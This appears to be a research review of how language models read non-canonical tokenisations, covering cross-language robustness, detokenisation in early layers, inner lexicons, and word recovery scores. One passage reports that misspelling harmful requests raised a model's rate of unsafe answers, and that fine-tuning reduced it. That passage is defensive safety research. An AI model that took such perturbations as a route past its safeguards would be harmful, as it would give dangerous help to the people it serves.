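Other evidence suggests that the ability to read non-canonical tokens starts to develop before instruction tuning. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B a passage in non-canonical tokens, then the same passage in canonical tokens, with a note that the two texts were identical. They measured the surprisal (negative log probability) of each token in the second copy. In the instruction-tuned model, including the non-canonical copy cut average surprisal from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token, which raised the probability of a typical canonical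 token from about 8% to 94%.

The model must therefore have recovered nearly all of the text, and it predicted that the second copy would use canonical tokens. During pretraining, surprisal stayed much higher, but the benefit of the retokenised copy kept growing, even after predictions without a copy had stopped improving. This test is easier than writing a free reply, because the model always has the correct canonical tokens up to the current point.

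Jain and colleagues also tracked the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With retokenised prompts, the rate rose gradually during pretraining and sharply with instruction tuning. The rate for canonical prompts rose in the same way, so the model's improvement at programming may explain much of the increase.

### Do models take split words for misspellings?

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both understand non-canonical text but treat it as full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the mistakes and soon produces nonsense. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the user writes badly.

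The idea is plausible because real typos also break up familiar words, as with "dicionary" above. In canonical text, a run of short pieces in place of a familiar word is therefore often a sign of a misspelling.

Two tasks tested the explanation on 500 common words, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in single characters and correct any typos. The base model succeeded on 90.8% of words and the tuned model on 92.0%. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word in single characters next to a misspelled word in canonical tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme", and had to say which one contained a mistake. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where chance was 50%.

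The first result is good evidence that the base model can identify split words, so its garbled replies do not come from a failure to read them. The second result is weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, because a model would score about 50% whether it took both words for misspellings or was just bad at the task. The tuned model's score when both words are in canonical tokens would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zheng and colleagues do not give it. With 500 questions, 55.8% is about 2.6 standard errors above chance, so the tuned model may have been slightly able to tell the words apart.

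Neither task tests whether base models imitate the supposed mistakes. The models might instead be imitating the short tokens. A model that writes one letter at a time is doing something it rarely did in training, so it could easily double a letter or lose its place in a word. Giving a base model real typos in canonical tokens would help to distinguish these explanations. If its replies were just as garbled, imitation of mistakes would be the better one.

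If a model handles split words and misspellings in the same way, training on one should help with the other. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B to respond to retokenised prompts as it does to canonical ones, and tested it on harmful requests with eight randomly substituted letters. These typos raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. Two fine-tuned versions stayed at or below 1%, although their fine-tuning included no typos.

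The benefit carried over only when the training prompts included harmful requests. A version trained only on harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of the misspelled requests. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the model learns to handle fragmented words of any kind and does not represent spelling mistakes as a separate category.

Direct comparisons of typos and retokenisation are inconclusive. Jain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B many altered versions of each HumanEval problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. It solved more with typos than with retokenised prompts, even though only the typos changed the text. That would make sense if retokenised text looks to the model like very badly misspelled text. But the comparison was uneven, because a typo changed one letter in a token, whereas retokenisation could break the token into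 many pieces. Jain and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that changing the text itself leads the model to a wider range of solutions.

### Twenty-seven languages

Most of this evidence is in English, which tokenisers tend to serve well. The exception in Zheng and colleagues' study is Chinese, where splitting text into single characters lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by only 3.6 points on a Chinese version of MMLU and 2.0 points on school mathematics.

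Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. For each prompt, they sampled five tokenisations uniformly from all those the vocabulary allows and averaged the results. These tokenisations can move canonical boundaries as well as add new ones. They retokenised the instruction and the answer options too, but not the system prompt. The table gives the average loss relative to the canonical score.

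| Model | Loss with random tokenisation | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about half as much on the English benchmarks, 12.3% and 20.6%. The studies differ in their tasks and sampling methods, so language may not explain the whole difference. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that models generally lost more on the two tasks with written answers than on multiple choice, the reverse of the English result, so writing out an answer doesn't always reduce the loss.

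The languages that lose the most accuracy differ between models. On a multilingual version of the ARC science questions, accuracy generally fell as the tokenisation became finer, but English stayed comparatively stable in all three models. In Llama, accuracy fell substantially even in German, French and Portuguese. Qwen3's larger losses were in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma's were in Basque, Dutch, Swedish and Croatian. In a separate test, Ghosh and Jyothi used the models' final hidden states to match sentences with their translations. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally more robust than the major European languages.

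They propose fragmentation, the average number of canonical tokens per word, as a cause. Words in a language with little space in the vocabulary are cut into more pieces, and the model may represent those words less securely. To test this, they used a model's answer to an ARC question under canonical tokenisation, along with the question's fragmentation, to predict whether the model would answer correctly after retokenisation. In English, one additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third. The estimated effect was nearly as strong in Chinese but much weaker in Italian and Basque, where the odds fell by only about 13%. Basque is among the languages with the largest losses, so fragmentation within a question can't be the main reason for those losses.

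A model can look robust because its tokeniser already splits text into very small pieces. Qwen3's tokeniser cuts Kannada, a language of southern India, almost into single characters. A typical Kannada sentence has about 10^9 tokenisations under Qwen3's vocabulary and 10^54 under Gemma's. With non-canonical tokenisations of the ARC questions in Kannada, Qwen3's score fell from 47.4 to 44.1 and Gemma's from 56.7 to 44.6. Qwen3 lost less, but there were also fewer ways to split its prompts. Ghosh and Jyothi left Kannada and several similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

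Longer sequences could also cause the losses, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the ARC test using only tokenisations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one. When the new sequences were the same length or slightly longer, English lost 0.1 points and French gained slightly, but Arabic lost 5.3 points and Hungarian 7.8. They conclude that the losses largely persist, but the average loss in this group was about 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for unrestricted random tokenisation in Qwen3-8B. Token boundaries clearly matter in some languages, but more than half of the average loss disappeared when length was restricted.

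The amount of training text in each language and that language's share of the vocabulary may also contribute. Languages with more training text usually have a larger share of the vocabulary, and Ghosh and Jyothi say they could not separate the two effects.

### Larger and newer models

Within one model family, size seems to help a little. Ghosh and Jyothi compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. As size increased, the loss from random tokenisation fell from 21.1% to 19.9% and then 16.2% on multilingual mathematics, and from 14.6% to 12.0% and then 10.8% on questions about a passage. On the multiple-choice tasks, the smallest model often failed to follow the instructions even with canonical tokens, so only the two larger models can be compared. The 14-billion model lost slightly less than the 8-billion model.

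*TokSuite* (2025) compared models with the Llama 3.2 architecture at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose with size, from 0.78 to 0.87 to 0.93, but robustness hardly changed in most categories of perturbation. It improved modestly on noisy text, but noise changes the text as well as its tokens, so that result does not isolate the effect of retokenisation.

Evidence from code is similarly indirect. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by adding a space after a full stop. In one case this turned the tokens ".factor", "ial" into ".", " factorial", and a model that had translated the program incorrectly then translated it correctly. They counted how often such changes turned a correct result into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. For changes in spacing,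 the largest model of each family had the lowest rate, at 5.7% to 8.5%. For changes in the style of names, differences between sizes were not statistically significant, and the largest Qwen model was slightly more sensitive than the smaller ones.

The model family appears to matter at least as much as size. In Jain and colleagues' programming tests, Qwen3-8B had the smallest performance gap between canonical and retokenised prompts, while Gemma and Pythia models had much larger ones. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-character prompts lowered scores on four question-answering benchmarks by 2 to 9 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 4 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B, but by 31 to 36 in Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama model is also much smaller, so this comparison can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

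None of these studies tests the strongest closed models. Ordinary text always passes through the tokeniser, so experimenters have to supply the token IDs directly, and outsiders can do this only with open-weight models and services that accept token IDs. Models that reason at length before answering might be less affected, since they can first restate the question in canonical tokens, but the mixed results for written answers make this hard to predict.

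## How does a model rebuild a word from its pieces?

Llama 2's tokeniser cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and none of the three input embeddings represents the word. According to the detokenisation hypothesis, the early layers combine such pieces into one representation of the word, which the later layers use. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to researchers who in 2022 found neurons in early layers that respond to split words, such as "Libertarian" split into "Libert" and "arian". Detokenisation is the first of the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

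The last piece of a word is the natural place to look for the rebuilt word. At "un", the word could still be "unusual". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "appiness" is the first position with access to all three pieces.

### Finding the whole word at its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, examined this position mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. (Their layer numbers, like those in most of the studies below, start from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

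Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the hidden state shows that the pieces form a word. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words, keeping final pieces such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that labelled each state by its four nearest neighbours was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. Its mistakes were understandable. For example, it labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%. They conclude that the signal comes from a complete word and not just from pieces that often occur together. However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because the hidden state at the last position has information from one more piece.

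Kaplan and colleagues next tested which word the state represents. They took words that have their own token, split each one at random or added a typo, and compared the state at the last piece with every input embedding in the vocabulary. This is the logit lens with input embeddings instead of output embeddings, because the aim was to identify the current word rather than the next one.

Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so the team copied the state of the last piece into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of X. The test succeeded if the model generated all the word's tokens from that single vector.

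| Input | Identified at the best layers | Identified at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split at random | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words without their own token | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

The first row shows that the model can rebuild a word from non-canonical pieces, and Yang and colleagues report similar recovery from single characters. The result in the last row led Kaplan and colleagues to propose that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than its vocabulary. The remaining 22.6% of multi-token words, which the model didn't repeat correctly from any layer, may be missing from that lexicon. The model could also have failed because a word's representation is spread over several positions or is in a form the repetition prompt can't use.

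Successes are also ambiguous, because if the last state only listed the pieces "un", "h" and "appiness", the model could repeat them without having represented the word as a unit.

### Earlier pieces fade as the word forms

The hidden state at the last piece of a word seems to do more than list the pieces, because they become harder to read from it in the early layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the token at a given position, the three tokens before it and the one after it. At most positions, the current and previous tokens stayed fairly readable through the early layers. At the last piece of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both fell sharply within the first few layers. First and middle pieces showed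 no comparable drop.

Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and see it as the footprint of a process that replaces the pieces with a unit. To measure it, they defined δ(t, i) as the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The erasure score of a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

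where the sum covers every position t in the sequence and the offsets i = −1 and −2. The sign is plus if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies before it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling". At "rolling", the probability of the current token drops by 0.8 and that of "pat" by 0.7. The other three terms are for tokens before the word, and each of their probabilities drops by 0.1. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.24. If the probabilities of the tokens before the word dropped as much as those of the pieces, the score would be negative, because the drop would not be specific to the pieces.

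The score works poorly for listing a model's words. Feucht and colleagues used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into high-scoring segments, and 44.9% of the distinct multi-token sequences they recovered from Llama 2 were words or named entities. But these included under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only about 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, and many of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists". This may be because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times larger, so it splits fewer common words.

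A linear probe trained on all kinds of tokens may fail at the end of a word because the information about the pieces is encoded differently there, rather than erased. The drop in accuracy shows that the state at a final piece changes in a distinctive way, which fits detokenisation, but it doesn't show that the information is gone.

### How attention finds the other pieces

Attention has to bring in the earlier pieces before the last position can represent the word. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention in Llama 2 7B for 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece attended to the first much more strongly than a single-token word attended to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the second piece attended to the first less strongly than the single-token word attended to its preceding token.

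Kamoda and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of GPT-2's smallest version, without running the model. In its first layer, the input at position i is the sum of a token embedding e_i and a position vector p_i. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score that determines how much position i attends to an earlier position j is

(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ + b(e_j + p_j)ᵀ,

where W and b come from the weights of one attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms that one can study separately.

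The term e_i W e_jᵀ depends only on the two tokens, so it measures how strongly one attracts the other. Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary entries by this term. In head 7, the top two entries were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head ranked " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" near the top. In head 1, by contrast, a token is most attracted to copies of itself.

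They compared the heads by AUROC, which here is roughly the probability that a token that often precedes the current one in web text outranks one that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. The first layer therefore tends to attend to tokens that are nearby and likely to precede the current one.

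This covers one layer of one small model, and it doesn't explain why complete words don't attend to their neighbours in the same way. The pair counts also come from canonical text. A head could have learned that "iens" follows " sap" because the pair is common, but canonical text never contains "th" followed by "e" as a spelling of "the".

### Words that the model can read whole or in pieces

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter tested splits of this kind. They used only English words that have their own token, 8,933 of them for Llama 2 7B, and split each into two valid tokens. The model processed each word once whole and once in pieces, with only the start-of-text marker before it. The single token thus serves as a reference for what the pieces should become.

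Their canonicity score is the cosine similarity, at layer 30, between the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and the hidden state of the same word as one token. It measures how closely the model's representation of the split word matches that of the whole word. The name is a little misleading, because every split in the experiment is non-canonical.

To check that the score reflects behaviour, Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by score and compared the model's next-token predictions for the split and whole versions of each word. The most probable next token was the same in 78% of cases in the top fifth, where the score averaged 0.97, but in only 24% of cases in the bottom fifth, where it averaged 0.65. Even a cosine similarity as high as 0.65 usually goes with a failure to read the word here.

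"Advanced" shows what failure looks like. When the model receives "ad", "vanced", its predictions are almost the same as for the whole word, and it expects continuations such as "technology". When it receives "advance", "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Two other words show the same pattern:

| Input | Canonicity score | Most probable next tokens |
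|---|---|---|
| shown | (reference) | in, on, below |
| sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | (reference) | household, income, sal |
| med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

Busigin and Pinter picked the words in the table from those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits, so they are extreme cases. Still, the model fails on "advance", "d" and "show", "n", which a person would find the easier splits. Neither "ad", "vanced" nor "advance", "d" occurs in canonical text, so the difference can't come from how often each pair appeared in training. One plausible reason is that "vanced" fits very few words, while "d" can begin or end thousands.

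However, the last piece alone doesn't determine how well the model rebuilds the word. The split "po", "or" scores 0.91 against "poor", but "err", "or" scores only 0.48 against "error".

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter used such contrasts to identify what each part of the network does. They paired a successful split with a failed one that has the same first or last piece.

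If two runs share the last piece, the embedding at the last position is identical, so any difference in the result must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. If they share the first piece, attention has the same information to draw on from it, so the difference must come from how the network processes the last piece.

They then used activation patching to copy one component's output at the last position from the successful run ("po", "or") into the failed one ("err", "or"), and measured how close the layer-30 state came to that of the whole word "poor". A patch with no effect closes 0% of the gap between the two runs, and one that brings the failed run as close to "poor" as the successful run is closes 100%.

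| | Same last piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a successful split | po + or | fo + lder |
| Its failed partner | err + or | fo + od |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
| Gap closed by the attention output of layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by the most effective MLP output | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

The 53% in the first column shows that layer 1's attention carries much of the information about the first piece that the last position needs. No other single component had as large an effect on these pairs. The patch also increased how often the failed run's top next token matched that of the successful partner's word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. The successful split itself matched in 60.4% of cases. Inserting the attention output of an unrelated word raised the failed run's figure only to 3.9%.

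When two splits share a first piece, their attention outputs at layer 1 are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so the patch only swaps in a near copy. The 1% in the second column therefore doesn't mean that attention is unimportant for those pairs. The similarity shows that attention transmits which piece came first, not whether the word has been rebuilt. The MLP's output differs between "fo", "lder" and "fo", "od", and it depends on both the last piece and what attention has added.

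Attention also links ordinary neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words.

Three of layer 1's attention heads account for most of the effect. Patching all three together closes 39% of the gap, whereas patching head 27 alone closes 17% and patching the other two together closes 7%. The heads' output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. At this point the state is still far from representing the whole word. When Busigin and Pinter set the MLP's output at layer 1 to zero in successful runs, the canonicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the MLP at layer 0 had a similar effect, but removing any single MLP after layer 3 made almost no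 difference.

### Longer words and other models

A word split into three or more pieces takes more layers to rebuild than a word split into two. Busigin and Pinter copied the full hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, that was layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

The middle pieces help pass information along. In five-piece words, replacing the states of all the middle pieces with those from a failed run lowered the score at the last piece by up to 21%. The drops from replacing them one at a time added up to less than that, so the positions can partly substitute for each other. This probably explains why each piece after the third requires less than one additional layer.

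The pair found both steps, the transfer by attention and the combination by the MLP, in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers varied with how each model encodes token positions. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to that distance.

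| Positional encoding | Models | Layer for two pieces | Layer for four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two OPT models, two GPT-2 models | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

The models do not divide this way by size, depth, training data or tokeniser. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for example, share a tokeniser and a training set, but they reach the 80% mark at layers 1 and 5 respectively. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary model can easily attend to "one position back", while a model with learned absolute positions first has to compute the distance from two position numbers. They have not tested this explanation. Training two models that differ only in their position encoding would test it more directly than comparing twelve existing models.

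The GPT-2 results fit Kamoda and colleagues' analysis better than they might seem to. The smallest GPT-2 attends to nearby, related tokens in its first layer, but in the two larger versions, copying the state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Attending to the right pieces early is evidently not enough to rebuild the word that early.

### Predicting a failed reading

If the early layers do most of the work, their states should show whether it has succeeded. Busigin and Pinter took the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity score and averaged the early-layer states in each group. The line from one average to the other gives a direction,

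d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖,

and the projection of a new state onto d is the probe's prediction.

At layer 2 of Llama 2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 when the split words appeared in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, it fell to chance. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on other words in sentences, which suggests that context has not changed the state much by that layer. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

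These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify, so a probe would do worse on the full set. Busigin and Pinter suggest using the probe to flag misread words before the model finishes its answer.

### Does the MLP look words up or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then produce the word, but they disagree about how the MLPs do this. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving the word from the inner lexicon. This fits earlier work that treats MLPs as key-value memories, in which a unit responds to a certain pattern (the key) and adds a stored vector (the value) to the hidden state. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP computes the word continuously from its inputs and has no separate entry to find.

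Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for retrieval by applying the logit lens to the MLPs' outputs for words with typos. The correct word appeared there a few layers earlier than in the hidden state, and for 70% of words it appeared in the output of at least one layer. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that the lens decoded as the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the rate at which the word could be decoded from the hidden state with the lens fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

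Part of that drop follows from the method, because the team removed vectors that pointed towards the word and then measured whether the state pointed towards it. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Given a country name split in two, the model named the capital correctly in 88% of cases. Random removals lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that decoded as the country lowered it to 41%. These outputs clearly matter for the answer, but they might help the model recall facts about the country as well as rebuild its name. Removing the same kind of output when the country name is a single token would help separate these two roles.

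The main evidence for continuous composition is a scaling experiment in which Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. The canonicity score rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal setting, and then declined. They conclude that the absence of a threshold or step rules out discrete retrieval.

That conclusion goes too far, because the scaling takes place after the MLP has computed its output. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector, halving that vector would still add half of it to the hidden state, and the score could still change smoothly. The experiment shows that the later layers respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's contribution. A test for lookup would vary the MLP's input instead, for example by blending the attention signal from "err" into the one from "po" in small steps. If the output switched abruptly from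 one word to another, that would suggest retrieval, while a gradual change would favour composition.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested the simplest kind of composition, addition. They took 3,432 English words that can be written as either one token or two, ran each piece through the model separately, and added the two hidden states. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation that maps these sums to the states of the whole words. For the other 687, they checked how often the rotated sum was nearest to the state of the correct word.

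Addition worked well through most layers in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and in the earlier layers of Qwen2.5 and Falcon. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the embeddings but hardly at all after that. But when the Llama models received both pieces together, the sum of the two states matched the whole word well in the middle layers. Peng and colleagues take this as a possible sign that Llama memorises more. The results would also make sense if Llama composes words in a nonlinear way that requires both pieces, so they don't show which explanation is right.

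Addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots. The meaning of "patrolling" doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling", so any account has to include a connection stored in the weights. But a lookup keyed to exact pairs of pieces can't be the whole explanation, because the model reads "ad", "vanced" correctly even though that pair doesn't appear in canonical text. It may have learned the connection from related strings, such as capitalised forms and typos that break the word in similar places.

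The two positions are also closer than they appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word, may store the same word in more than one layer, and is not a key-value dictionary. A continuous function like this can store arbitrary associations. It is still unclear how sharply the MLP's output changes from one word to the next.

### Words without a token of their own

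The canonicity score requires a single token as its reference, so all the evidence for the two-step mechanism comes from English words that the model ordinarily reads as one token. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such token. The model could also represent a split word in a different but equally usable form, which would be scored as a partial failure. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge both limits.

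The evidence for naturally split words is less direct. Some of it comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who used the rebuilt words to extend Llama 2's vocabulary. They took the earliest hidden state from which the model could repeat a word, and used linear maps fitted on existing tokens to convert it into an input embedding and an output embedding. After a short training run that refined only the new embeddings, the model could read and write the word as one token.

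In Arabic text, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the new embeddings were averages of the pieces' embeddings. In English, the figures were 17.1% and 7.1%. The state at the last piece must therefore contain much of what the model needs to emit the word. In another 11% or so of the English cases, the model instead predicted the word's old first piece, and so began a spelling that the larger vocabulary had made non-canonical.

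Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended this method to fourteen languages, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method is most needed for languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Odia, an eastern Indian language that takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. For most of these languages, embeddings derived from hidden states worked better than averages of the pieces. These embeddings worked poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, presumably because it hasn't learned to rebuild their words well.

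Mehta and colleagues also found that models often form part of a word before the whole word. The tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could already repeat "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth. The researchers conclude that the inner lexicon contains intermediate units as well as words. But the first-layer state at "ay" may only contain the identities of the tokens "L" and "ay", which would be enough to repeat "Lay".

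## What changes inside the model when a whole prompt is cut differently?

Most evidence on how models rebuild words comes from studying one split word at a time. A prompt in non-canonical tokens contains many split words at once, and the model has to use them to answer a question. For example, "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens ("What", " is", " natural", " gas" and "?") but twenty tokens when each character is its own token.

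Two studies from 2026 examined the hidden states of models that received prompts with non-canonical tokenisations. Yang and colleagues looked for the canonical words in those states and then tried to remove them. Jain and colleagues measured how far a new tokenisation shifts the hidden state from which the model starts its answer.

### The word recovery score

Yang and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions in single characters to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. At each layer ℓ, they compared the hidden state at every character with all the input embeddings in the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done for single words. They kept the five best matches at each position and pooled them into one set, P_ℓ. If T is the set of distinct canonical tokens in the text, the word recovery score is

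R_ℓ = |T ∩ P_ℓ| / |T|.

For the question about natural gas, T has five members, and the pool can hold up to 100 tokens, five from each of the twenty positions. If the pool at some layer contains every canonical token except " natural", the score is 4/5, or 80%.

This definition is generous in that it counts a token at any position, even one far from the word. It also counts single-character tokens, such as "?", which the model did not have to put together. But it is strict in requiring the exact token, so "Natural", or "natural" without its space, would be a miss.

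Yang and colleagues checked the first problem by accepting a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores were slightly lower but rose and fell at the same layers as before. Varying the number of matches kept per position from one to twenty also changed the level of the scores more than their pattern. The pattern was also similar when they split the canonical tokens at random instead of into single characters. They do not report how often the pool contains plausible words that are absent from the text, such as " oil". That figure would show how much of the score comes from context or chance.

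The table gives the accuracy each model lost with single-character prompts, in percentage points, followed by its recovery score at the best layer.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.5, 96.8% | 2.3, 53.8% | 35.8, 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.0, 96.6% | 4.0, 55.4% | 33.8, 71.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.9, 96.4% | 9.1, 51.1% | 33.4, 55.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.8, 95.7% | 8.2, 51.6% | 30.8, 58.6% |

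The words also become decodable at different depths in the two models. In Gemma, most are decodable from the early layers onward. In Llama, only about a quarter become decodable early, and most of the others do so in the middle and late layers.

### Recovery does not rank models by robustness

Word recovery alone doesn't explain robustness in these models. Gemma fits the pattern of more recovery and less accuracy loss, but Qwen and Llama reverse it. Qwen recovers about half the words and loses little accuracy, while Llama recovers more than Qwen on every benchmark and loses far more accuracy. Mistral-7B recovers a similar share of words to Qwen, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give.

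Yang and colleagues argue that recovery in the early layers matters most, and comparisons within a model family support this. On ARC-Easy, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and the larger models recovered more words early. Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7 points, about ten times as much as the 9B version, and its early recovery was weaker. But larger models are better at many things, so comparing two or three models per family cannot separate the effect of early recovery from that of general ability. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that no single architectural feature they examined explains the differences between families.

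Qwen's low score may partly reflect the measurement method. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character canonical tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, where Gemma recovered 82% and Llama 72%. These longer tokens include most of the content words in a science question, yet Qwen answered 93.3% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. So it probably represents many of these words in a form that does not closely match their input embeddings.

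Separate embedding tables are one possible reason. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B tie their embeddings, meaning they use one table for both input and output, while Qwen2.5-7B has two tables. As a state approaches the output, it moves towards the output embeddings, and in a tied model those are also the vectors that the recovery score uses. Yang and colleagues doubt that tying matters, because the two smaller Qwen models are tied and still recover less than the 7B model. But those models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of tying.

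### Removing the recovered words

A word can be decodable without the model using it, so Yang and colleagues also tried to delete the words. For each canonical token t, they edited the hidden states at that token's characters, from a chosen layer to the last:

h ← h − (h · w_t) w_t,

where w_t is the token's output embedding. Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when the edits began in the early layers. The later the edits began, the smaller the loss, until it nearly disappeared. Yang and colleagues conclude that the recovered words are a necessary intermediate step.

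The formula deletes the component along w_t only if w_t has length one, and they do not say whether they rescaled the output embeddings. The table shows what the edit leaves of a, the state's component along w_t, assuming that the layers in between add nothing in that direction.

| Length of w_t | Left after one edit | Left after three edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75a | 0.42a |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3a | −27a |

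Short vectors would leave much of the word in place, while long ones would push the state further and further in the opposite direction, which could disrupt the model regardless of what the direction represented. Editing the same positions along the output embeddings of unrelated words would help to rule this out, but Yang and colleagues report neither this control nor a test with random directions. They also don't report whether the recovery score fell after the edits.

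Another problem for Qwen is that the team found the words with input embeddings but removed them with output embeddings. In several models with separate input and output tables, a token's two vectors are nearly at right angles. If that also holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the edit leaves almost all of what the decoder detected in place, and the loss of accuracy must have some other cause. The problem does not arise in Gemma and Llama, where the two vectors are the same.

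The effect of the starting layer is also hard to interpret, because edits that begin earlier cover more layers, and almost any harmful edit would do more damage that way. Yang and colleagues infer that in Llama, the quarter of words recovered early matters most. But the run that starts early also edits the later layers, where most of the words are decodable. Editing only a few layers at a time would separate the effects of early and later layers.

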